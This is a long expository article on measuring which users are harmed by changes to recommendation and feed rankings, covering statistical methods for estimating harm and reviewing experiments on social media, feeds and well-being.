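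An evaluator who estimates the correlation between the two outcomes can also estimate the fraction of users harmed. If 60% of users stay under each ranking, that fraction is 24% × (1 − correlation), so a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 would mean that between 2.4% and 12% of users are harmed. Even a large average gain can leave some people worse off. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the share of good outcomes doubles from 25% to 50%, but the change still harms someone unless the correlation is at least 0.58.

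*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) shows that data on what people choose for themselves can also help. Suppose the app lets a comparable group of users choose between A and B, and 80% of them stay. Only 60% would stay if everyone had B, so at least 20% of users stay with their own choice but would leave under B. Those users must have chosen A, so B would harm at least 20% of users.

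Mueller and Pearl apply this reasoning to an invented drug that, in a trial, raises survival from 21% to 49% among both men and women. After adding data on patients who chose whether to take it, they calculate that 21% of men would survive without the drug but die with it, and that no women would.

The method assumes that an option affects people the same way whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. Some users may stay because they enjoy having a choice, in which case the 20% estimate would be too high.

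### How badly the worst-affected users do

The fraction of users harmed does not show how much they lose. Another measure is the average effect on the worst-affected users, such as the worst-affected tenth.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the fraction of users harmed determines the average effect on the worst-affected tenth. If B harms 3% of users, the worst-affected tenth consists of those users and another 7% whom B doesn't affect, so retention in that tenth falls by 30 percentage points. If B harms 17%, it harms everyone in the worst-affected tenth, and retention there falls by 100 points. In the example with heavy and light users, the true drop is between 30 and 100 points.

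The measure is more useful for outcomes with many possible values, such as hours of sleep or a satisfaction score. Comparing the least satisfied tenth of users under A with the least satisfied tenth under B can miss harm, because these may be different people. Suppose one user rates A at 8 and B at 2, while another rates A at 2 and B at 8. The lowest rating is 2 under both rankings, although switching from A to B lowers the first user's rating by 6.

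Kallus's *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) shows that average effects within groups can be used to calculate a minimum for the average harm to the worst-affected users. Light users are half of all users, and their retention falls by 6 points on average, so retention among the worst-affected half must fall by at least 6 points on average. The fall could be much larger, because the average for light users may combine gains for some with greater losses for others.

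In the French data, switching to the public programme raised the share of people who found work by an estimated 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But Kallus found that the average effect was negative in a group containing about 56% of the job seekers. An analysis that used only age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region detected no significant risk of harm. Failing to detect a risk may therefore mean only that the evaluator lacked the right information about people. Kallus, who worked at both Netflix and Cornell University, considers the method particularly relevant to online platforms, where average effects are often small. He notes, however, that little of their data is public.

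### An objection to counting people

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that counting the people harmed treats small and large losses alike. With three or more options, this can produce contradictory recommendations. They demonstrate this with three hypothetical tuberculosis treatments, but the same contradiction can also arise when comparing users' satisfaction scores for three rankings.

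| User | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Switching from A to B helps two users and harms one, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. A company that made every change that helped more users than it harmed would keep cycling through A, B and C, while average satisfaction stayed at 2.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare options by average utility, which always gives a consistent order once someone has decided how much each outcome is worth. They also point out that when outcomes have more than two values, bounds on the fraction harmed are often too wide to show whether an option does more good than harm. These are good reasons not to choose a ranking by the number of users harmed alone, but weaker reasons not to report that number. When the company switches from A to B, the average stays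 at 2 even though the third user falls from 3 to 1. How to weigh that loss against other users' gains is a separate decision from whether to report it.

### Searching for groups with different effects

The split into heavy and light users worked well because the example was built around it. A real company could divide its users in many ways, such as by age, country, phone or language, and the more groups it tests, the more differences it will find by chance. If no group really differs, testing 30 groups at the usual 5% threshold will produce 1.5 false findings on average, with a 79% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) simulated 30 groups with no real differences, and 3 appeared to differ.

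The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 30 groups, a p-value would have to be below about 0.0017. This prevents most false findings but also misses many real differences.

Xie and colleagues developed a tool for Snap that instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. For 30 groups and a limit of 5%, the first threshold is 5% × 1/30, the second is 5% × 2/30 and so on. The procedure accepts every finding up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its threshold. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni would accept only the first finding, but Benjamini–Hochberg would accept all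 three.

In one such search, researchers at Snap traced a decline in a measure to the people who viewed the most posts, which led them to a fault that was slowing down the app.

Measuring effects on small groups also requires very large experiments. In a test with 100,000 users, a group that makes up 5% of users has only 5,000 members. To estimate the effect on that group as precisely as the overall effect, the company would need about 20 times as many users, or 2 million, assuming that outcomes vary as much within the group as they do overall. Comparing the effects on two equal halves of the users takes about four times as many users as estimating the overall effect with the same precision. If the company knows in advance which group it is worried about, it can run a smaller test by including a larger share of people from that group.

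The largest platforms have enough users for this. *Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that uses 20 experiments with half a billion users each, so a 5% group would contain 25 million people. The system estimates effects for different segments of users and searches for ranking policies that improve the company's chosen measures. Before it recommends a policy, it checks that the results are statistically significant and that the segments are stable, because a policy designed for light users is of little use if many of them are heavy users a month later.

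Evaluators should define the groups by what people did before the test, because the ranking may change how much they use the app. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) did this in a trial with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The researchers divided participants by the number of days they had visited in the previous 30, which put 56,514 people in the lowest group, 20,822 in the middle and 22,664 in the highest. They also compared people who had and had not posted, and people who had and had not seen offensive comments. They found no strong evidence that the effects differed between groups. This check can still miss opposite effects on people in the same group, because those effects cancel out in the group's average.

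Machine-learning models can combine hundreds of characteristics to predict an effect for each user. But each prediction is an estimate of the average effect on people with the same recorded characteristics, so a model could predict the same effect for Maya and Tom. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) also warns that the average prediction for a group can differ from the effect measured for that group in the experiment. The company should compare the two wherever the group is large enough.

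### Giving the new ranking only to some users

If the company knows that the effects differ, it can give B to the heavy users and leave the light users on A. Overall retention would then rise from 60% to 63%, and B would harm at most 4% of the heavy users, or 2% of all users.

Choosing the option with the better average effect for each group can still harm more people than a set limit allows. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) used data on a medical procedure to test several rules for deciding which patients should receive it, with a limit of 2% on the fraction harmed. Rules based on average effects exceeded the limit. The most cautious rules greatly reduced the harm but assigned the procedure to far fewer patients.

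*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) offers a firmer guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes. For each new user, the method starts from the hypothesis that B would harm that person and assigns B only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. Nobody can observe the harm itself, so the method measures the evidence using past participants' outcomes that are compatible with harm, such as leaving under B.

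In a randomised experiment, this method limits the chance that a new user receives B and does worse because of it. The limit is set in advance and holds even if the model of users' outcomes is wrong, although with a bad model, many people who would benefit from B may not receive it. The guarantee holds for users on average, not for each individual, and it assumes that new users resemble those in the experiment.

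### Switching the same person back and forth

The app could learn more about Tom himself by showing him both rankings in turn. Each user would have their own random schedule, unlike in a switchback test.

Suppose Tom gets A for six weeks and B for six weeks, in random order, and every Sunday the app asks him what share of that week's viewing he is glad about. His answers average 70% for A and 45% for B. If his answers normally vary by about 10 points from week to week, the standard error of the 25-point difference is about 6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

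This works only if the outcome can happen repeatedly. Tom can sleep badly in many weeks, but he can permanently delete his account only once. The effect of each ranking also has to appear quickly and disappear when the ranking changes.

The comparison becomes unreliable if a ranking's effects last after a user is switched to the other one. Suppose the first week of B gives Tom a permanent habit of watching clips at midnight, and from then on he is glad of only 45% of his viewing each week under either ranking. The test would show little or no difference between the rankings, although B has done him more harm than if the effect had faded. The company could ignore data from the first few days after each switch, but the celebrity sleep reminders affected late-night viewing for at least eight weeks. With a holdout group on A, the company could measure lasting effects on average, but not identify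 which users they affected.

Counting the users who score lower under B would also exaggerate the harm. Even if B affected no one, about half of users would have a lower average in their B weeks by chance. The evaluator can correct for this chance variation when estimating how much the effects vary. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(10² − 6²) = 8 points.

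In *Combining observational and experimental data to find heterogeneous treatment effects*, Peysakhovich and Lada (2016) used 60 days of data on each of 120 million Facebook users to estimate, without a randomised experiment, how each person's time on Facebook changed with the number of posts from pages they followed. These estimates are biased because pages post more on eventful days, when people would spend more time on Facebook anyway. But if the bias is greater for people with larger true effects, the estimates can still rank users correctly by effect size. When the researchers reanalysed an A/B test that had shown a new kind of recommendation to about 400,000 people, the estimates helped predict who would respond more. An evaluator could use such estimates to decide which groups to examine, but not to count the people harmed, because a correct ranking doesn't show which users have negative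 effects.

### When staying is bad for the user

All of these calculations depend on the chosen outcome, which Kallus acknowledges may not represent the impact that matters. If the outcome is whether a user stays, someone who has been trying to quit and finally succeeds under B counts as harmed, while someone who would have quit under A but can't stop using B counts as better off.

The company could use a different yes-or-no outcome, such as whether people say they are glad of the time they spent, but it would have answers from only some users.

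Suppose staying is good for the light users but bad for the heavy ones. B then harms the heavy users who would leave under A but stay under B, between 6% and 10% of that group. Overall, B harms between 6% and 20% of users, instead of between 3% and 17%. Giving B only to the heavy users, which seemed the safer plan, would harm 3–5% of all users and help at most 2%.

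## What studies have found about differences between users

The heavy and light users in the retention example are hypothetical, but studies of real users provide good evidence that personalised ranking affects usage of a service most among people with unusual tastes. The evidence that social media harms particular groups, such as young women, is weaker, and most of it comes from studies of people who left a platform rather than studies that changed the ranking.

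### Random posts instead of a ranked feed

*Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026) describes an experiment on an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has almost 200 million monthly users. From February through December 2023, about 2 million randomly chosen users received posts drawn at random from everything published in their language, while another 6 million kept the usual ranking. To produce the random feeds, the platform replaced the list of numbers representing each user's tastes with random numbers centred on the average user's. Participants did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their behaviour because of it.

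Kalra's analysis covers 231,814 people who used the platform in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. The main outcome was the toxicity of the posts they shared, and the platform's records showed which posts they had seen. Google's Perspective tool scored the text of each post for rude or disrespectful language, and Kalra chose the cut-off for toxicity by comparing the scores with the judgements of students who read Hindi.

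In the first month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group. Kalra sorted both groups into fifths by how toxic their feeds had been in December.

| | Least exposed fifth | All users | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed in a month | Up from about 10 to 13 | Down 27%, from 19 to 14 | Down 49% |
| All posts viewed | No fall | Down 14% | Down 23% |

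The random feed reduced average exposure to abuse but increased it for the least exposed fifth of users, which an evaluator who saw only the average would miss. Arithmetic partly explains this pattern. If 7% of all posts are toxic, a random feed raises the toxic share for someone whose personalised feed was 2% toxic and lowers it for someone whose feed was 20% toxic.

The difference in exposure is well established because the groups are large and based on behaviour from before the experiment, and Kalra registered the comparisons in advance. Someone who saw unusually many toxic posts in December might have seen fewer in February anyway, but that applies equally to the control group.

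### How people responded to the random feed

Time on the platform fell by 35%, from nearly 7 hours a month to about 4.5. Kalra takes this as a sign that users value personalisation because it saves them from searching. It could also mean that they wasted less time, and the experiment did not test which explanation is correct.

Across all users, the number of toxic posts shared fell by 20% in the first month, less than the 27% fall in the number seen. The most exposed users shared fewer toxic posts in total, but they became more likely to share the ones they saw. In later surveys, they reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total exposure to toxic posts may have fallen by much less than 49%. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the random and personalised groups, and it was large enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage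 points.

Kalra's mathematical model separates the influence of the feed from the user's own taste:

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

Here s is the toxic share of the posts a user passes on to others, q is the toxic share of their feed, p is the toxic share they would choose by taste alone, and θ (theta) is the influence of the feed, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user's taste and feed are both 10% toxic, and a random feed lowers q to 5%. Then s falls to 5% if θ is 1, but only to 8.7% if θ is 0.2.

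The model implies that an algorithm that maximizes engagement will match each feed exactly to the user's taste. It therefore cannot represent one of the main worries about engagement-based ranking, that it shows people more abuse than they want. It also leaves out another, that months of recommendations may have helped to form the taste users had in December, which the model assumes is their own.

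No company is likely to launch a random feed, so the experiment is of little help in choosing between two good rankings. Users who see fewer toxic posts are also not necessarily better off. But a company that reduces the effect of its ranking for everyone should check whether the users who saw the fewest toxic posts now see more.

### An app that teaches children to read

Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, tested a change in the opposite direction. Freadom is an Indian app that helps children aged 3 to 12 learn to read English through short illustrated stories. The app had previously relied on its editors and some simple rules to select the stories. For two weeks, a random group of children received personalised recommendations in one section of the app.

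The recommendations came from matrix factorisation, a method that infers tastes from patterns in many users' choices. If children who finish stories about dinosaurs also tend to finish stories about volcanoes, the model will suggest volcano stories to other children who like dinosaur stories.

The researchers gave a child 1 point for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting it and 0.3 for only opening its description. Scores in the personalised section rose by 60%, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. Scores across the whole app rose by 14%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 28%. This overall rise suggests that children did not simply move from other sections to the personalised one.

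Children who liked less popular stories gained substantially more than other children, and those with longer histories on the app also gained more. The first result makes sense because editors choose stories for the typical child, and the second because the model has more data on children who have read more. Differences that follow from how the system works are more credible than those researchers find by searching through dozens of groups.

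The trial included only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, so it provides no evidence about new users. The gain was 87% among children who had never engaged with the section before the trial, but the standard error was 25 points, so this is not clearly larger than the overall gain of 60%.

Agrawal and colleagues did not measure learning. More reading is probably better for a child than more scrolling, especially since teachers helped select the stories, but the extra time may have replaced other reading or play.

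Together, the two experiments give good evidence that personalisation affects use most among people whose tastes are far from the average. There is at least one exception, since Kalra's least exposed users did not watch less, even though the random feed changed what they saw by more than it did for people in the middle.

### Accuracy for different groups

Researchers have also compared how accurately recommenders predict the choices of different demographic groups. In *All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) scored recommenders separately by age and gender, using film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Accuracy differed between groups in both datasets, but the largest group did not always get the best recommendations. In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou,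 Mitra and Stinson (2022) found that accuracy was lower for women than for men and declined with age.

An average can hide such gaps. Suppose an app's recommender has an average NDCG of 0.40 for the 80% of users who are under 50 and 0.25 for the rest, which gives an overall score of 0.37. A new model that scores 0.43 for the younger users and 0.20 for the older ones raises the overall score to 0.384, although it serves the older users worse.

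It is well established that recommendation accuracy can vary between groups of users, but not that any one group always gets worse recommendations. Accuracy scores calculated offline depend on what the old system showed people. If it rarely showed older users the less popular films they would like, a new system could score poorly for them even if its recommendations would suit them. Neophytou and colleagues found that how much people used a service and how popular their choices were both strongly predicted accuracy. A gap in accuracy between men and women may therefore partly reflect differences in how much they use the service.

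### Who prefers an algorithmic feed

Polls show large differences in what users say they prefer. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll of Americans. An earlier YouGov poll, in January 2025, asked 1,156 US adult citizens about their preferences.

| Group | Prefer chronological | Prefer algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2026 | 46% | 26% |
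| Heaviest users of social media, 2026 | 38% | 44% |
| All, 2025 | 51% | 24% |
| Under 30, 2025 | 30% | 51% |
| 30 and over, 2025 | 57% | 16% |

The age gap is far too large to be due to chance. Sky TG24's article on the 2026 results, *Feed social* (2026), also reports a strong link with age and suggests that the heaviest users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it.

Another possible explanation is that people who already like algorithmic feeds spend more time on them. A third is that heavy users tend to be young. In the 2025 poll, 43% of people under 30 used social media for at least five hours a day, compared with 13% of older adults, so about half of these heavy users were under 30. If preferences depended only on age, about 33% of heavy users would prefer an algorithmic feed and 44% a chronological one. The 2026 poll found nearly the reverse, so age probably does not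 explain the whole difference. This calculation is rough because the two polls may define heavy users differently.

The difference matters when a company averages its results. If it counts every hour of viewing equally, someone who spends five hours a day on the app counts ten times as much as someone who spends half an hour. The results will then mostly reflect the people most likely to favour the algorithm.

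### Leaving Facebook or Instagram before an election

Well-being studies come closer to measuring who is harmed. Before the 2020 US election, researchers from universities and Meta recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

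*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) combined users' answers into one index of mood. The index improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who deactivated Facebook and by 0.041 for people who deactivated Instagram. If mood follows a bell curve, either effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

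The Facebook result is solid for the people who took part, although fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study. The Instagram result is less certain. In Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' 2025 working paper of the same title, its p-value is 0.016 on its own but 0.14 after correcting for the study's many other outcomes, which is above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Older Facebook users and younger women on Instagram

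The gains from leaving Facebook appeared to come mainly from people aged 35 and over. The gains from leaving Instagram appeared to come from women aged 18 to 24, whose mood improved by 0.111 standard deviations (p = 0.002). The other age and gender groups gained less than half as much, and their gains could have been due to chance.

The p-value of 0.002 for young women on Instagram is evidence only that their own gain was not zero. Testing whether Instagram affects them differently from other users requires comparing the groups, and the p-value for differences between the four groups was 0.062. For Facebook, the p-value for the difference between older and younger users was 0.046.

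The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, and they call them exploratory. They looked at five characteristics for Facebook and four for Instagram, without correcting for the number of tests. With nine tests, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and both differences have p-values well above that. The finding about young women fits a widespread concern about Instagram, so it is worth testing again in a study designed for that purpose.

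Subgroup results are worth retesting because a larger study may not find the same difference. In the 2018 deactivation experiment, people who began in a worse mood benefited more from leaving Facebook. The 2020 study, which was about 20 times as large, found no significant difference by initial mood or between heavier and lighter users.

Even a confirmed difference would not show that Instagram's ranking was responsible, because people who leave lose much more than the ranking. In Allcott and colleagues' study, phone tracking showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, while people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Many of those apps also have ranked feeds. A young woman who felt better without Instagram might feel no better with a chronological version of it. The seven-week experiment on X changed only the feed, and it found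 no significant effect on well-being.

### Surveying the same teenagers several times a day

Most studies that repeatedly survey adolescents about their social media use and mood find no link on average, according to *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*. In *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, Nowak (2026) writes that there is no clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. An average near zero could mean that the apps make little difference to anyone, or that they help some teenagers and harm others.

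Beyens, Pouwels, Valkenburg and other Dutch researchers (2020) surveyed 63 teenagers six times a day for a week for their paper *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*. They compared each teenager's happiness after using social media with the same teenager's happiness at other times, so that differences in general happiness between teenagers would not affect the results. After looking at posts without contributing (passive use), 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

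### How noise can look like a difference

*Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* (Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski, 2025) reanalyses the data and argues that these percentages are misleading.

Each teenager gave about 34 answers on a seven-point scale, and one person's answers typically varied by about a point for reasons unrelated to social media. If half of the answers followed passive use, the difference between the average answers in the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.35 points. By this rough calculation, about 69% of the teenagers would appear to feel better or worse after passive use by more than 0.14 points, even if social media affected nobody. Vuorre and colleagues treat 0.14 points as roughly the smallest change a person would notice.

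The model Beyens and colleagues used reduces this problem by pulling each estimate towards the group's average, but the individual estimates remain imprecise. When Vuorre and colleagues took the uncertainty into account, only one of the 63 teenagers had an effect that was credibly larger than 0.14 points, and that teenager felt better. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, so they do not show that social media had no effect on them.

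Pulling the estimates together also makes people look more alike than they are, so Vuorre and colleagues calculated the percentages from the model's estimate of the whole population. In that estimate, the link between passive use and happiness has a mean of 0.17 points and a standard deviation of 0.42. If the links follow a bell curve, about 23% of teenagers feel worse by more than 0.14 points, because that cutoff is (0.14 + 0.17)/0.42 = 0.74 standard deviations below the mean.

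| After passive use | Original figure | Recalculated figure | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel worse | 10% | 23% | 8–39% |
| Feel little or no different | 44% | 24% | 17–37% |
| Feel better | 46% | 53% | 36–69% |

The correction more than doubles the share who feel worse, so it does not support the view that teenagers are all alike. The standard deviation is estimated at 0.42, with a range of 0.25 to 0.61, which is good evidence of some variation in this sample. For active use, such as posting, the estimate is 0.12, and the true value could be close to zero.

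The link between app use and mood can differ between teenagers even if the app's effect does not. One teenager may scroll on the bus with friends and another alone in bed after an argument. Their moods afterwards would differ even if the app affected neither of them. An experiment that randomly assigned when each teenager could use the app would remove this problem.

### Whether the same people are affected six months later

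If some teenagers are lastingly vulnerable to social media, those who feel worse after using it in one study should also tend to do so in the next. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Changing or stable?* with 297 Dutch adolescents. They sent each one 126 short surveys over three weeks in late 2019, and did the same in June 2020. The correlation between the teenagers' results in the two periods ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, depending on whether the outcome was well-being, self-esteem or closeness to friends.

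Pouwels and colleagues conclude that the effects change substantially over time. The first COVID-19 lockdown fell between the two studies, which makes real change plausible. But noise would also lower the correlation. Even if nobody's true effect had changed, the correlation would be only 0.5 if half of the variation in each set of results were noise, and 0.25 if three-quarters were. The teenagers completed 58% of the surveys in the second study, down from 77% in the first.

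Under either explanation, a company that wants to protect the users it harms would have difficulty using a label such as "harmed by passive use", because the label would be a poor predictor of how the same teenager responds six months later.

In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues recommend that researchers either look for characteristics that explain why people differ or study individuals closely, one at a time. The video app could study Tom this way by switching him between rankings A and B at random. It would need to repeat the test from time to time, because a ranking that suits him during a busy term may not suit him in the holidays.

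## Testing a feed from outside the company

Companies ran most of the A/B tests described so far and chose which rankings to test, what to measure and which results to publish. They have little commercial reason to find out whether a feed makes people lonelier or more hostile to their political opponents. Outside researchers study such questions, mainly in four ways.

| Method | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
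|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Volunteers install software that reorders, hides or adds posts before they see them | How a different feed affects real people | It usually can't change feeds in phone apps |
| Automated accounts | Researchers create accounts, let software operate them and record the posts they receive | What the platform shows to different kinds of account | Nobody is there to be helped or harmed |
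| Donated data | Users give researchers records of what they saw and did | What real people saw | Without random assignment, causes are hard to establish |
| Joint experiment | The platform changes the feed for consenting users, and academics help to design and analyse the test | How a change to the real feed affects people | The company decides whether the experiment happens and supplies the data |

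Records donated by users might show that Tom receives far more short clips at midnight than Maya does, but not how much of the difference comes from the ranking and how much from their earlier choices. The 2023 Twitter audit used a browser extension to collect posts. Newer extensions can also change the feed for a random group of volunteers.

### Five alternative feeds during an election

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 US adults between September 2024 and February 2025. The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other. Three of the rankings came from a contest with academic judges, and the organisers chose the other two.

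Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension sent roughly the first 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged, with the same delay, so slower loading could not explain a difference between the groups. About 1,300 to 1,400 people received each alternative ranking, and about 2,700 were in the control group.

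The table gives effects on polarisation and experiences in standard deviations (SD), and effects on time in minutes a day. A negative figure for experiences means that people reported worse experiences. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook time | X time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
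| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
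| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

The overall fall in polarisation, 0.027 SD, is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The index combines people's comfort with having friends from each party and a "feeling thermometer", on which they rate their warmth towards each party's voters from 0 to 100. The average gap between the two ratings was about 40 points, and the new rankings reduced it by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. But the 95% confidence interval for the thermometer result alone runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of 0.1, so that comparison is less certain than the result for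 the whole index.

The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, along with their plan to combine the five rankings. With ten outcomes, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.005. The published estimates imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarisation and 0.002 for experiences, so the evidence that the feeds worsened people's experiences is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

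The experience questions asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something "bad for the world". Add News had the largest falls in both polarisation and reported experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read. It also mentions that the team had little chance to refine the rankings with users first. An evaluator who judged Add News by its benefit to society might therefore approve a feed that its users liked less.

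The estimated effect on general well-being was close to zero, at −0.003 SD, with a confidence interval of about 0.04 SD either way. This rules out an average effect as large as the 0.06 SD improvement in mood that people reported after leaving Facebook, if the two scales are comparable. The experiment also found no significant average effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

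Time on Facebook fell by about 7% and time on Reddit by about 11%, while time on X rose by about 11%. The team can't explain this pattern. The rise on X came from people who were already using it for more than five minutes a week, but Diverse Approval reduced time on X. These results show that a ranking designed for another purpose doesn't always reduce engagement, though the increase on X doesn't establish that users valued the extra time.

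### Different effects on Democrats and everyone else

The effects on polarisation and well-being did not differ significantly by party, race or gender, but the effect on news knowledge did differ by party. Participants were asked which of five recent political headlines were true. Under the new rankings, scores fell by 0.15 SD among people who were not Democrats and rose by 0.05 SD among Democrats, though the rise could be chance. This difference was not visible in the average effect of −0.02 SD. It would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 24 comparisons of this kind in the paper.

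The effect on time also varied, with men spending about 0.3 minutes more a day on the three sites under the new rankings and everyone else spending 0.7 minutes less. Stray and colleagues have not yet published results for people who saw unusually many political or toxic posts before the experiment. Those comparisons could matter more than the demographic ones, because moving toxic posts down can do little for people who don't see any.

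### Who took part, and what the extension missed

More than 255,000 people began the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. About 17,000 installed its extension, 9,386 qualified for the final sample, and 3,739 completed the last survey. Recruitment cost more than $400,000. Similar shares of the treatment and control groups dropped out, so the comparison is probably fair. But people who install research software and keep it for months may react differently from other users. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

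At least 30% of participants' social media use had to be on a computer. Just over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites. For many people, the extension probably changed only a small part of what they saw.

The "six months" in the paper's summary is the length of the whole project. Two rankings started in early September, the other three started in October, and the last survey took place in mid-January. The effects on attitudes therefore reflect at most about four months of a changed feed. They are also based partly on answers from the week before the election, when Facebook users in three of the five ranking groups had seen their new feed for only one or two weeks.

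Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings, because the ranking would also reach phones and creators might post more constructive material. The first reason is fairly convincing, but the second depends on how creators would respond. They might instead learn which phrases the software rewards, and a test on a small share of users can't show which they would do.

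### Ten days of less hostile politics on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted a narrower kind of post. They used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

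The researchers ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. Participants saw their normal feed for three days. Then one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group, and the other inserted extra ones. A week later, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on the same 100-point thermometer. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The confidence intervals are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 for the first effect and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the second, but results in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone.

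When the extension moved hostile posts down, users surveyed within the feed also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100. These effects did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they may have been brief. Neither the changes in engagement nor the differences between groups of users were significant.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11 degrees, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 points is the change in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which also shrinks when people feel less warmly towards their own party. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. They also admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and asked them to use X every day in a browser, so their participants probably received a much stronger dose of the intervention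 than a typical user would.

### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a working paper from the University of Warwick, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding abusive posts harmed users. Their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. It used software to predict what share of people would call a text toxic, and hid the text if that share was above a third. Half of the control group saw everything, and the other half had posts hidden at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of losing posts in general.

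The filter removed almost all toxic content, which made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the treated group saw. But among the 664 desktop users in the analysis, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms was 0.15 SD higher with the filter (p = 0.003). Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 on a 27-point scale. Hiding posts at random had no significant effect.

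The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points relative to the control group, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. If the estimate is right, Kallus's rule for yes-or-no outcomes implies that the filter pushed at least 12% of participants over that threshold. The true share could be higher, because the filter may also have brought some people below the threshold.

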